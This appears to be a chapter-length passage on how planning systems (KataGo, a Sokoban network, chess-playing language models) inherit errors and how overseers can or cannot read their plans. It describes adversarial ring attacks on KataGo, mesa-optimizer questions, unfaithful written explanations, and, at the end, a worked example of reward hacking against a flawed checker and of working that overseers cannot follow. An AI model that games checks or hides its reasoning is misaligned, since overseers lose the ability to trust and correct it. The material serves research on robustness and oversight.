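Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's network and trained a second program, the adversary, in games against it. The adversary could run the network on any position but couldn't read the weights. Its tree search picked its own moves in the usual way but drew KataGo's replies from KataGo's policy. The adversary therefore learned moves that work against KataGo, whether or not they would work against other opponents. Training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary began to win.

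The first adversary exploited the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the scoring rules used here, a few enemy stones left inside an area can stop it from counting as territory. KataGo, playing without search, passed while such stones were still on the board, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. In all 250 games sampled, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its final move. A search of 32 visits was enough to defeat this attack.

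Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary against the defended version. Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo and produced a different attack, which also works against search.

### A ring of stones

In Go, players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group.

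The adversary first places a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up into a closed ring. Over the next hundred or so moves, the adversary surrounds the ring from outside, trapping it between the small group and the outer stones. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, which even a beginner might see. Instead it plays elsewhere until the adversary captures the ring and takes a decisive lead. For most of the game, the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often falls sharply only one move before the capture.

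| KataGo's visits per move | Version of KataGo | Games won by the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Defended | 100% |
| 4,096 | Defended | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Undefended | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Undefended | 82% |
| 10 million | Undefended | 72% |

The last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary loses to human novices, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

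### Why the network misjudges rings

To check that the ring itself causes the error, Wang and colleagues changed the colour of a single stone so that the ring no longer closed. The change had almost no effect on the true state of the game, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions very differently.

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested a mechanism in a discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network was convolutional, so in each layer information mostly travelled from a point to its immediate neighbours. To count a group's liberties, the network might learn to pass a running total from stone to stone. This works for a group that branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can go round and include the same liberties again, so a ring with five liberties might seem to have ten. Wu estimated that large rings in real danger occur in fewer than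 0.1% of ordinary games, so training would do little to teach the network a more complicated method. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and the lack of examples were the main causes.

Later evidence counts against the part of this explanation about the network's design. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly, and found that it also misjudged rings. They consider self-play a likely cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own blind spot never meets one that exploits the mistake.

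### How much search helps

Wang and colleagues took ten positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win that game. They then gave KataGo more search and checked whether its top choice became a winning move.

| Visits | Positions played correctly, out of ten |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

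So search does help, but these positions came from games against an earlier adversary that had trained against KataGo at no more than 256 visits. The final adversary trained against up to 131,072 visits and set deeper traps. In the games it won against KataGo at ten million visits, KataGo's last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in the earlier games. Wang and colleagues also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move. Even with a billion visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

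The search applies the rules of Go, so it detects the capture if a simulation gets that far. But few simulations will get there if the network gives the capturing moves a low probability, and if the network also rates every earlier position as won, the results of the other simulations won't direct the search towards the capture. Suppose the network rates every position before the capture as a 99% win. After 1,000 simulations, 20 of which have reached the capture, the average estimate is still about 97%. From then on, the search will try the opponent's replies that lead to the capture more often and the average will fall, but it may need an enormous number of simulations to get to that point.

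Leela's errors on its forgotten puzzles were easier to correct because the network's estimate usually improved as soon as the search tried the right move. With rings, the estimate stays wrong for many moves in a row. Search is therefore much better at correcting errors that disappear one or two moves later than errors that persist along the whole line.

### Defences and the attacks that beat them

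KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. At first only 0.08% of self-play games started from such a position, but the resulting networks beat the original adversary almost every time. Tseng and colleagues tested whether this and two other defences would hold against adversaries trained specifically to beat them.

| Defence | Games won by a new ring attack (KataGo-style program at 65,536 visits) | Attacker's training compute, relative to the defender's |
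|---|---|---|
| Ring positions added to training, as of May 2024 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 42% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% |

The transformer result is a weaker test than the others because that program had relatively little training. It reached top human strength only with about 32,768 visits per move, and its attacker had used far more compute in total. Still, the original adversary, which loses to amateurs, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits without training against it.

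The nine rounds of training gave KataGo some protection. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the final defender at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The final defender was also weaker than the original KataGo, which won 66% of the games between them. Each defender learned to resist the attacks it had trained against, but small changes to the ring or the stones inside it were enough to defeat it again. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu explained that ring fights have an enormous number of variations, and that what the network learns from ordinary fights does not carry over well to them.

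Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could recapture, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits against the network of December 2023. Wu found that the network's raw outputs stayed the same whichever version of the repetition rule applied, although the rule decides the game here. He described the fault as a blind spot of two or three moves in both the policy and the value estimate. Because it is short, search corrects it more easily than the ring fault.

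In August 2026, the KataGo project started using transformer networks for self-play. Its announcements describe them as stronger and more efficient but report no tests against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume the new design has removed the weakness.

### When the policy and the value disagree

The network's policy and value outputs can also contradict each other, because AlphaZero's training never compares them. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) studies the consequences in small games whose correct results are known.

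Researchers trained AlphaZero on noughts and crosses until it played perfectly with search, then checked the network's value estimate for every legal position. In some positions the policy chose a winning move while the value estimate predicted a loss. The estimate was confidently wrong in about 4% of positions, and the errors were largest in positions that training had rarely or never reached. Because the program still played perfectly, nobody could have found these faults by watching its games.

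Grupen and colleagues looked for more errors by making AlphaZero play its lowest-rated move at every turn, which led to positions that were poorly covered in training. In 100,000 games on a 4×4 board, they found over 10,000 endgame positions that three separately trained networks all misjudged badly. In Connect Four they found over 50,000. These totals don't measure how often the errors would matter in normal play.

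Grupen and colleagues measured disagreement by turning the values of the next positions into move probabilities, each proportional to *e*^*v*, and calculating how far the program's usual move probabilities diverge from them. The measure is flawed because it can be above zero even when the policy and the values agree on the best move. Suppose one of four moves wins, the other three lose, and the network values them correctly at 1 and −1. The formula gives the winning move a probability of only 71%, so a policy that always plays it gets a divergence of 0.34. This may partly explain why a version trained from random positions, with very accurate values, still scored badly on the measure.

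The proposed remedy is to choose some training moves from the values instead of from the search, and to add rotated or mirrored copies of the positions whose value changes most when they are rotated or mirrored, since it should stay the same. In the difficult 4×4 positions, this cut the value error by 55% and the divergence by 76%.

An overseer could use disagreement between the policy and value outputs as a warning sign that takes little compute to check, but agreement would not show that the network is right. In the passing attack, the policy passed and the value output predicted an easy win. The two outputs were consistent, since passing makes sense for a player that is far ahead, but both were wrong.

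### From the network to the planner

KataGo's search inherits faults from its network. Expert iteration can then return them to the network, because the next policy learns to copy the mistaken search. When a ring of stones appears in a training game, the result might correct the value estimate, but only if the opponent, which is the same program, captures the ring.

This limits what an overseer can learn from a search tree. In a ring position, KataGo's tree may show a 99% chance of winning, based on thousands of visits, and an expected line of play in which the ring survives. The tree accurately records how KataGo chose its move, but the evaluation behind the choice is wrong. Wang and colleagues could identify the mistakes because one of them was a Go expert who could work out the right move independently. An overseer who understood the problem less well than the planner could not check the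 tree this way.

Comparing the planner with other programs may not help either. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which other teams had trained separately, and found that they misjudged rings just as badly. If several planners learned in similar ways, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

### Competence and goals

KataGo loses to the ring attack because its estimate of who is winning is wrong, and nothing suggests that it has learned a goal other than winning. These experiments therefore show failures of competence and are not direct evidence that a planner would inherit a harmful goal from its network.

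They do show how it could. A network that had learned to value the wrong outcome would influence the search in the same way as one that misjudges rings. Suppose the hospital's engineers replaced the planner's points with a value network that had learned to score green doors highly. The search would find the quickest route to a green door, and the log would show that this route had the highest score.

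A wrong goal would also be harder for search to correct. When KataGo searches deeply enough, it reaches the capture, and the resulting position shows that the network's estimate was wrong. If the robot in the hospital lobby searched further ahead, it would only get better at reaching green doors, because nothing in the search would show that they were the wrong goal.

Failures of competence can also be dangerous when somebody has a reason to cause them. The Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games, then used it without a computer's help to win 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

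## A Sokoban network that learned to plan without a planner to copy

Leela's policy looks ahead, but it learned from a search, so its look-ahead may have come from copying the search or from the demands of chess. A network trained without search helps separate these explanations. If it also learns to plan, engineers can't keep planning out of a network just by not giving it a planner to copy.

Researchers have studied such a network in the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

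### A network that benefits from waiting

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The network earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. It had no world model and no record of a planner's choices.

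The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps its activations from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished calculation, which Leela's network can't do. Each layer stores 32 numbers for every square and updates them mainly from the neighbouring squares. Nothing in the design represents a search tree or a simulated future.

After a billion training steps, the network solved 99% of the levels in a test set, while three networks with built-in planning structures solved between 56% and 84%. Guez and colleagues then made the trained network stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The unchanging picture gave it no new information about the level, but its performance on a harder set of levels improved by about 5%.

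Guez and colleagues concluded that the network had learned an approximate planning algorithm. They judged planning by behaviour, partly because they questioned whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to emulate a planner almost perfectly, a question that matters for distilled policies. But a reader of *Pacing Outside the Box*, a 2024 post about later work on the network, pointed out that the extra time might act like extra layers, which would help the network recognise more complex features of the current position.

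Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own copy of the network and found that it sometimes gains computing time by walking in a circle before pushing any box, although every step lowers its score by 0.1 points. When they made it wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. When they retrained it with a smaller penalty for standing still, it often stood still instead.

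The waiting prevents greedy mistakes. The network could solve some levels only with extra time. Without that time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes. The network learned this thinking phase, which nobody had designed, because it led to more reward.

### Reading the plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside another copy of the network. They trained probes to predict two facts about each square:

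- the direction from which the player will next step onto it, if ever
- the direction in which the player will next push a box off it, if ever

Both facts depend on what the network will do later in the level. Each probe received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the square, yet the probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself.

The predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets when drawn as arrows on the board, although an arrow is sometimes missing. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a similar probe that could predict at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Look-ahead in Leela's network seems to fade around the seventh move, but a Sokoban step covers only one square and Sokoban has no opponent to predict.

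The routes take shape over the first few steps of a level. Arrows spread forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet, and the network extends several routes at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which works from the start and the goal at the same time. If every position offers three moves and the solution takes ten moves, a search from the start may have to examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two searches that meet in the middle examine about 2 × 3⁵ = 486.

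In some levels the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the process, so these don't show how often the network corrects itself. In a more systematic test, they gave the network five extra steps in each of 1,000 levels, and the decoded plans became steadily more accurate.

### Changing the plan

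To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They changed the network's activations so that the squares on the short route registered as "never" and the first square of the long route registered the direction needed to follow it. The routes were for the player in half the levels and for a box in the other half. For comparison, they also made random changes of similar size to the activations.

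| Layer changed | Player took the long route | With random changes | Box took the long route | With random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In the examples shown, the rest of the decoded plan also changed to fit the long route, so the intervention seems to have changed the plan and not just the next move.

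Taufeeque and colleagues tried similar changes in difficult levels that they had not built for the purpose. They could redirect a box in at least one of the three other directions in 82.5% of cases, but in a given direction in only 49.3% on average. The changes tended to fail when the new push would obviously trap the box. When they stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it.

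### How a path grows

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues went further in *Interpreting learned search* (2025), working out much of the algorithm from the network's weights. They published a revised account as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026).

Each layer has 32 numbers for every square, and a channel is one of those numbers taken across the whole board, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers found that 59 of them store future moves, and called these path channels. In a "down" channel for boxes, for example, a high value on a square means the player will push a box down from there. Some path channels store roughly the next ten moves, and others, the long-term channels, store moves up to about 50 steps away. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened.

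A kernel is a small grid of weights that a layer uses to update each square from its own value and those of its neighbours. The kernels build a plan in five overlapping stages.

1. Starting. Kernels that read the board mark the beginnings of paths at the boxes and targets.
2. Extending. Other kernels continue each path in a straight line, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Weaker kernels add turns, so a path usually turns only when it can't go straight on.
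3. Stopping. Negative values at walls, boxes and targets keep the paths from running through them.
4. Pruning. When a path reaches a dead end, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it. This erases the last part of the path and lets another branch grow.
5. Choosing. Where a box could go in several directions, the channels for those directions suppress one another until only the strongest remains.

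The extension kernels encode how a move changes the position of a box or the player. They are therefore part of a world model, which the network learned without being given one.

In one 20×20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction where it could go up or turn left. It went up, turned at a wall and ran into a second wall. The negative value there spread back and weakened the path, so the left branch could grow until it met the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the second wall positive, the network kept the dead end and planned a route through the wall. In a test on 512 levels, the same kind of change prevented this pruning in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones.

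Taufeeque and colleagues also tested how much the network relies on the path channels to remember its plan. They replaced the values in these channels with values computed from a single picture of the board, which removed everything carried over from earlier steps. The share of medium-difficulty levels the network solved fell by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because replacing the values in 37 randomly chosen path channels still reduced the share by 41.3%. These reductions are relative to the original success rate, so a network that normally solves about 77% of the levels would solve about 32% without its memory in the path channels.

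Changing the path channels for boxes and the player made the network take a different move in 88.1% of cases. A case again counted as a success if the intervention worked for any alternative move, so this figure overstates how reliably the intervention could produce a particular one.

They also used their account to extend the network's range. The network had trained only on 10×10 levels. It solved the 20×20 level above but failed on a 40×40 version because the values in the path channels faded after 10 to 15 squares. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve the larger version without further training, while a factor of 1.4 made the plan get stuck in a loop. For levels of this size, the researchers had to replace the network's output layers with a small probe. An overseer who measured how far such a network plans therefore could not assume that the limit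 would stay the same after a small change to its weights.

### Whether the network is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues call the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer" in their conference talk *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*. Hubinger and colleagues' definition of the term requires both a search through options and an internal objective that scores them.

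The evidence that the network considers several options has become stronger. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans, evaluate them and choose the best. They had found no representation of a plan's value, and the waiting time a level required did not depend on how many positions a standard search algorithm had to examine. Later work found that in a level with two equally good routes, the network represented both complete routes at once, and then one suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels that caused the suppression, both routes remained.

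It is less clear that the network scores these options on an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the strength of a path's activations to a value estimate, because this strength falls at dead ends and determines which path survives. But it doesn't measure how good the result would be. In one test, they set up a 13-square route and a 7-square route, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer route because its activations were stronger on arrival. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the 7-square route.

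The network therefore tends to choose a route that it can finish computing quickly, even though training penalised every step the player took. This is usually also a short route, because the network extends a path by about one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues consider the difference between favouring quickly computed routes and favouring short ones benign, but it is an example of a learned preference that matches the training objective in ordinary levels and differs from it in unusual ones.

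A sceptic could say that the network only spreads signals across a grid and keeps the routes that connect. It never works out the final positions that different whole plans would produce and compares them. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes an even simpler method in an earlier network from the same laboratory, which solved mazes by marking dead ends until only the correct path was left. The post calls that network "technically a learned optimizer", but one with a very limited range of goals.

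The researchers' descriptions also vary. The 2025 version of the Sokoban paper has "value function" in its title, the talk refers to "sort of a value function", and the abstract of *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* calls the algorithm "planning-like" without mentioning a value function. The network clearly plans in Bush and colleagues' broader sense, which requires an agent to form plans, evaluate them by their predicted consequences and act on them. It meets the stricter definition only if the strength of a path counts as a score on an objective.

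How the network's goal is stored matters more than the label for predicting what the network will do. Bush and colleagues show examples in which it changes its plan when walls appear or disappear, as the hospital robot needed to do at the locked door. But its weights make its paths start at the targets, and it has no input for what a target is worth. If the designers decided that boxes on targets were now worthless, the network would presumably keep planning routes to the targets until they retrained it, just as the robot's policy kept delivering the cancelled parcel.

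### The work behind a readable plan

An overseer with these tools can see where the network plans to push each box, by which route, and which branches it has abandoned. This is much closer to a planner's log than anything researchers have recovered from Leela. But Taufeeque and colleagues could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels, and they can't explain how the network determines when to switch from one box to another. Moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

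This took a great deal of work, even though the network is very small. It has 1.28 million parameters, compared with roughly 100 million in the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied and 124 million in GPT-2 small, an early language model. The researchers inspected every channel by hand. The laboratory's research began with the maze network in February 2023, and the first version of the detailed account appeared in 2025.

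Some of that work carries over to similar networks. Four more copies, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels, and a simple automatic method could find many of them. However, the method tested which channels predicted future moves in each direction, so the researchers already had to know what they were looking for. Sokoban also makes these channels easier to find because each square on the board has its own place in the network and every move is in one of four directions. As Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge, a language model's goals and possible actions are much less clear.

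### Training with and without a planner

A network can evidently learn to plan without distillation. The Sokoban network learned from rewards alone, and its mechanism for choosing between directions appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. A developer who avoided distillation because of the risks of planning might therefore still get a network that plans.

The task and the network's design probably helped it learn to plan. A hasty move in Sokoban can make a puzzle unsolvable, and a network with a memory can improve a plan over many steps. In the slides for *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush and colleagues report preliminary evidence that a network without such a memory also plans in Sokoban, refining its plan from layer to layer.

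It is still unclear whether distillation makes planning more or less likely. The Sokoban network seems to plan further ahead than Leela's, as one would expect if an external search reduced the need for internal planning, but the two networks also differ in game, design and size. A fairer test would train one design twice, once on rewards and once on a search's choices, and look for plans in both. Guez and colleagues came close by also training their networks to imitate an expert policy, but they compared how accurately the networks matched the expert on new levels, which doesn't show whether the networks planned.

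If engineers keep the planner, an overseer can compare a distilled policy with it, which is an advantage over learning from rewards alone. Sandmann and colleagues traced Leela's forgotten solutions to distillation by running the original search on the same positions. The Sokoban network has no original planner. Taufeeque and colleagues could compare its solutions with those of a standard search algorithm only because Sokoban has simple, exact rules and a clear goal. A habit such as pacing, which the network developed because it needed time, would not appear in any planner's records.

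## Language models trained on search, with the steps written out or left out

The students in the game programs learned to output a move or a list of numbers, and researchers had to reconstruct everything else from the students' activations. A language model outputs text, so engineers who distil a search into one can choose whether it also learns to write down the search steps.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token can depend on everything already written. Written steps can therefore help the model reach its answer, but it does not necessarily use them.

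### One position, three targets

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) includes an endgame with Black to move. The best move is to push a pawn to d1, where it becomes a queen and gives check. White's king captures the new queen, and Black's king then captures a rook. Capturing on c5 with the king and capturing on b7 with the rook also look promising. To teach a student model this decision from a search, engineers could train it on any of three targets.

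| Target | What the student learns to write | What an overseer can read |
|---|---|---|
| The final choice | "Promote on d1" | Only the move, which seems to give away a queen |
| A record of the search | All three moves, White's replies, the resulting positions and their scores | Why promotion scored highest and what the search rejected |
| An explanation | Prose describing how the promotion wins a rook, with the expected line of play | A reason in ordinary language, which may not be what determined the choice |

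An overseer can check a record step by step, by replaying the moves under the rules of chess and comparing the scores with an engine's. An explanation leaves more out, and it can include claims that its line of play doesn't show. In the published example, the model estimates Black's advantage at about 5.22 pawns, partly because Black will eliminate both of White's passed pawns. The four-move line given with this estimate includes neither capture. The claim may be correct, but an overseer would have to analyse the position further to find out.

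Researchers can test whether written steps determine an answer by changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes, much as Jenner and colleagues did with Leela's activations. In this case, researchers could edit the record so that the promotion loses, then let the model continue writing. If the model still promoted the pawn, something other than the record must have determined its move.

### Search around the model and search inside its text

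*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) compares a search program that calls a language model with a model that writes out the search itself. The paper's model has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on text about chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. It can list the legal moves in a position, estimate the chance of winning after each, and write out the position that a move leads to. It therefore serves as a policy, a value estimate and a world model.

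For chess, the estimates came from Stockfish, whose scores the researchers converted into winning chances with the formula

winning chance = 100% / (1 + *e*^(−0.00368*c*)),

where *c* is the advantage in hundredths of a pawn. An advantage of 5.22 pawns becomes a winning chance of about 87%. Schultz and colleagues also trained their model to name Stockfish's preferred move, so unlike Ruoss and colleagues' network it could finish won games alone.

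In the external version, a separate program runs a Monte Carlo tree search like AlphaZero's and queries the model at each new position. For chess, the search uses no game engine, so the model must also supply the legal moves and track the board. If the model's output breaks the required format, the search assigns that position a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

| Simulations per move | Estimated chess Elo |
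|---|---|
| None | 2,923 |
| 100 | 2,988 |
| 250 | 3,088 |
| 500 | 3,131 |
| 1,000 | 3,157 |
| 2,000 | 3,209 |

The scale comes from ratings for fast games, which the versions with search were too slow to play, so the differences between ratings are more informative than the ratings themselves. An overseer can read the search tree much as they could read AlphaGo Zero's. The model itself predicts the positions in the tree, as MuZero does, but it writes them in chess notation rather than as hidden states.

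For the internal version, Schultz and colleagues distilled a search into the model. They used Stockfish to build trees three levels deep, following the five best moves at each position, and converted the trees into text that covers one branch at a time. The text lists moves and their values, then shows the position after one of those moves and the values of the replies. At each position, the best value for the player whose turn it is gets passed back up the branch. In the endgame above, such a text would follow the promotion and White's capture to the end of the branch before turning to the moves on c5 and b7. After training on these texts, the model could write out a whole search and choose a move without any outside program. The prompt specified how many moves to consider at each position and how many levels to search.

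The model played better as the requested tree grew. The largest trees in these tests had four moves per position and two levels, or about 20 positions beyond the starting one, far fewer than in the external searches. The internal and external versions' ratings are not directly comparable, because the researchers stopped the internal version's games once either side was ahead by the equivalent of 12 pawns. The training trees did not include the quickest wins, so the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions.

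In one position, the model first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out a search of its three best moves, it instead chose a capture on g6, the only winning move. This change and the model's improvement with larger trees suggest that it uses its written search. But writing more text also gives a model more computation, which could help on its own, as standing still helped the Sokoban network. The model produced a tree of the requested shape for 99.6% of 5,980 sampled positions, but a correctly shaped tree can still contain wrong scores or have little influence on the move. Editing the scores in the tree to see whether the move changes would be a more direct test.

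### Using search records to teach reasoning

*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* describes an attempt to improve a language model's general reasoning with search records from games. The researchers trained programs similar to MuZero on four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello. They recorded the programs' searches, each with 50 simulations, and replayed the records under the rules of the game to remove any with errors.

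A short text in ordinary language describes each remaining record, covering the chosen move, at most one alternative and, where available, one reply by the opponent. The student therefore learns from an excerpt of the search and doesn't have to reproduce the planner's calculation. A fifth of the training examples are questions about the board, such as which moves are legal.

The researchers trained models on these texts in two ways. In the first, the model imitated the texts directly. In the second, the student model wrote its own answer, and a fixed teacher model, which could see the search record when the student could not, indicated which token it would have written next at each point. Training then moved the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's.

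As a control, the researchers repeated the second method with moves and short justifications from a simple rule-based player that did no search. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model. The mathematics score is an average over six benchmarks, and the model had not trained on any of the games.

| Training | Mathematics score | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1 | 15% |
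| Imitating the search texts | 30.3 | 20% |
| Teacher with the rule-based player's moves | 33.9 | 35% |
| Teacher with search records | 36.6 | 45% |

The control achieved almost 80% of the best method's gain in mathematics and two-thirds of its gain in games. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than search, such as practice with legal moves, structured answers and clear rules. Results for other models were weaker. Llama-3.1-8B's mathematics score fell slightly after training with search records, from 19.5 to 19.2, and its results in games were the same as with the rule-based player. A larger Qwen model that already reasoned at length won 62.7% of its games, up from 53.7%, but its mathematics score barely changed.

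The small Qwen model's share of legal moves fell from 65% to 35% when it was trained to imitate the search texts directly, and its early gains in games faded as training continued. The researchers attribute this partly to forgetting. The model may also reach positions unlike those in the texts, the same mismatch that Miłosz and colleagues found in chess.

To examine whether the students had learned to choose moves as a search does, the researchers used another language model, GPT-5.6, to extract the positions considered and the move chosen from the students' reasoning. They then ran a new search from the same position. The students won most often when the chosen move had a high search value and matched the search's preference. Good moves would win games however the student found them, so this correlation doesn't show that the written reasoning determined the move. The method that worked best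 also never required the student to write out a search, so an overseer can't assume that the student's text records one.

### A chess model that learns to explain

Bhaskar and colleagues used repeated search to improve explanations. Their model, QUEEN, connects a Leela network to a general language model with about 3 billion parameters. The Leela network processes the position, and the language model uses the resulting activations while writing.

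The researchers first trained the connection between the two with questions about the board, such as which pieces would attack a given square after a sequence of moves. They then trained QUEEN on explanations that GPT-5.6 Sol, a much larger OpenAI model, wrote for 15,000 positions. After that, they ran seven rounds of a loop that resembles expert iteration.

1. The model explains a position and names three promising moves.
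2. It explains the position that follows each of those moves. If one of these explanations recommends a mistake, the procedure moves to that position and starts again from there.
3. Another language model combines the three explanations into one for the original position, covering why the best move is best and what is wrong with the others. Its instructions forbid it to add anything new.
4. Stockfish compares the new line of play with the old one where they first differ, and the researchers discard the new explanation if its move there is worse or illegal.
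5. The model trains on the explanations that remain.

Stockfish also replaces one of the three moves if all of them are mistakes, so part of the improvement comes from an outside planner.

Over the seven rounds, the model's estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, with one setback in the fifth round. GPT-5.6 Sol was rated 2,071. Each rating comes from only 32 games, but the overall gain is too large to be due to chance. The Leela network on its own still plays better than QUEEN.

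QUEEN's explanations improved less than its play. GPT-5.6 Sol judged how accurately each model used chess concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. It gave QUEEN 2.76 and itself 3.61, although QUEEN was about 600 rating points stronger at chess. A judge may favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN's explanations are weak. If an explanation describes a tactic that isn't on the board, combining explanations can carry the error into the next round's training data.

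They also tested whether QUEEN simply takes the Leela network's preferred move and then invents a reason for it. In 1,000 positions with at least five almost equally good moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network 53.8% of the time, so it does more than repeat the network's choice. This doesn't show that the written reasoning determines the move, though, because the language model could also depart from the network's choice through calculations it never writes down.

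Other results suggest that the prose is at most part of the cause. In the endgame example, QUEEN names the promotion as the best move before it describes White's reply and Black's capture of the rook. A model writes in order, so the later description cannot have influenced which move it named. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN's first move avoided a serious mistake 91.6% of the time, but its whole line of play did so only 68.8% of the time. So in about a quarter of the puzzles where the first move was sound, the line given to support it contained a serious mistake later.

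Much of QUEEN's skill comes from the Leela network. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written description of the board, before the seven rounds of training, the share of puzzles with a sound first move fell from 73.9% to 9.7%. An older Leela network looks ahead internally, so some of the foresight behind QUEEN's explanations may come from calculations that never appear in the text.

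### How reasoning training resembles expert iteration

Many current language models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. Developers improve this working with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model makes many attempts at each problem, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

In the simplest version, the model trains only on its successful attempts. If it produces an attempt *y* with probability *p*(*y*), and the attempt passes the check with probability *q*(*y*), the training target is

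target(*y*) = *p*(*y*) *q*(*y*) / Σ *p*(*y*′) *q*(*y*′),

where the sum runs over all possible attempts. This resembles expert iteration because extra computation produces something better than the model's typical attempt, the model learns from it, and the next round starts from the improved model. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts will solve it at least once in eight attempts about 83% of the time, so even a weak model can generate useful training examples.

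As with AlphaGo Zero's search, the process depends on what the model already tends to do. If no attempt succeeds, the model has nothing to learn from. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models already have abilities such as correcting errors before reinforcement learning, which then has to encourage models to use them.

Developers can also train a model on real search records before using reinforcement learning. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025) did this with solutions that standard search algorithms had generated for Sudoku and other puzzles. Harder puzzles needed demonstrations with more backtracking, in which the solver abandons a line of attack and returns to an earlier point.

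Training based on a check of the final answer differs from expert iteration in three ways. First, a tree search compares the options at each decision, while a check of the final answer scores the attempt only as a whole. A successful attempt may include useless or mistaken steps, and training makes those more likely too.

Another difference is that in reasoning training the result acts directly on the policy, whereas game results reach AlphaGo Zero's policy only indirectly. Suppose a model solves problems in three styles, one of which exploits a flaw in the checking program.

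| Style | Passes the check | Share at the start | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful working | 80% | 30% | 52% | 49.5% |
| Quick guess | 20% | 60% | 26% | Under 1% |
| Exploiting the flaw | 100% | 10% | 22% | 50.4% |

Careful working becomes more common at first, but the exploit overtakes it by the fifth round. This is reward hacking, and the model learns it without a planner recommending the exploit. The calculation would be the same if the third style were not an exploit but an honest method written in a shorthand that no overseer could follow. Checking only the answer gives the model no reason to keep its working readable.

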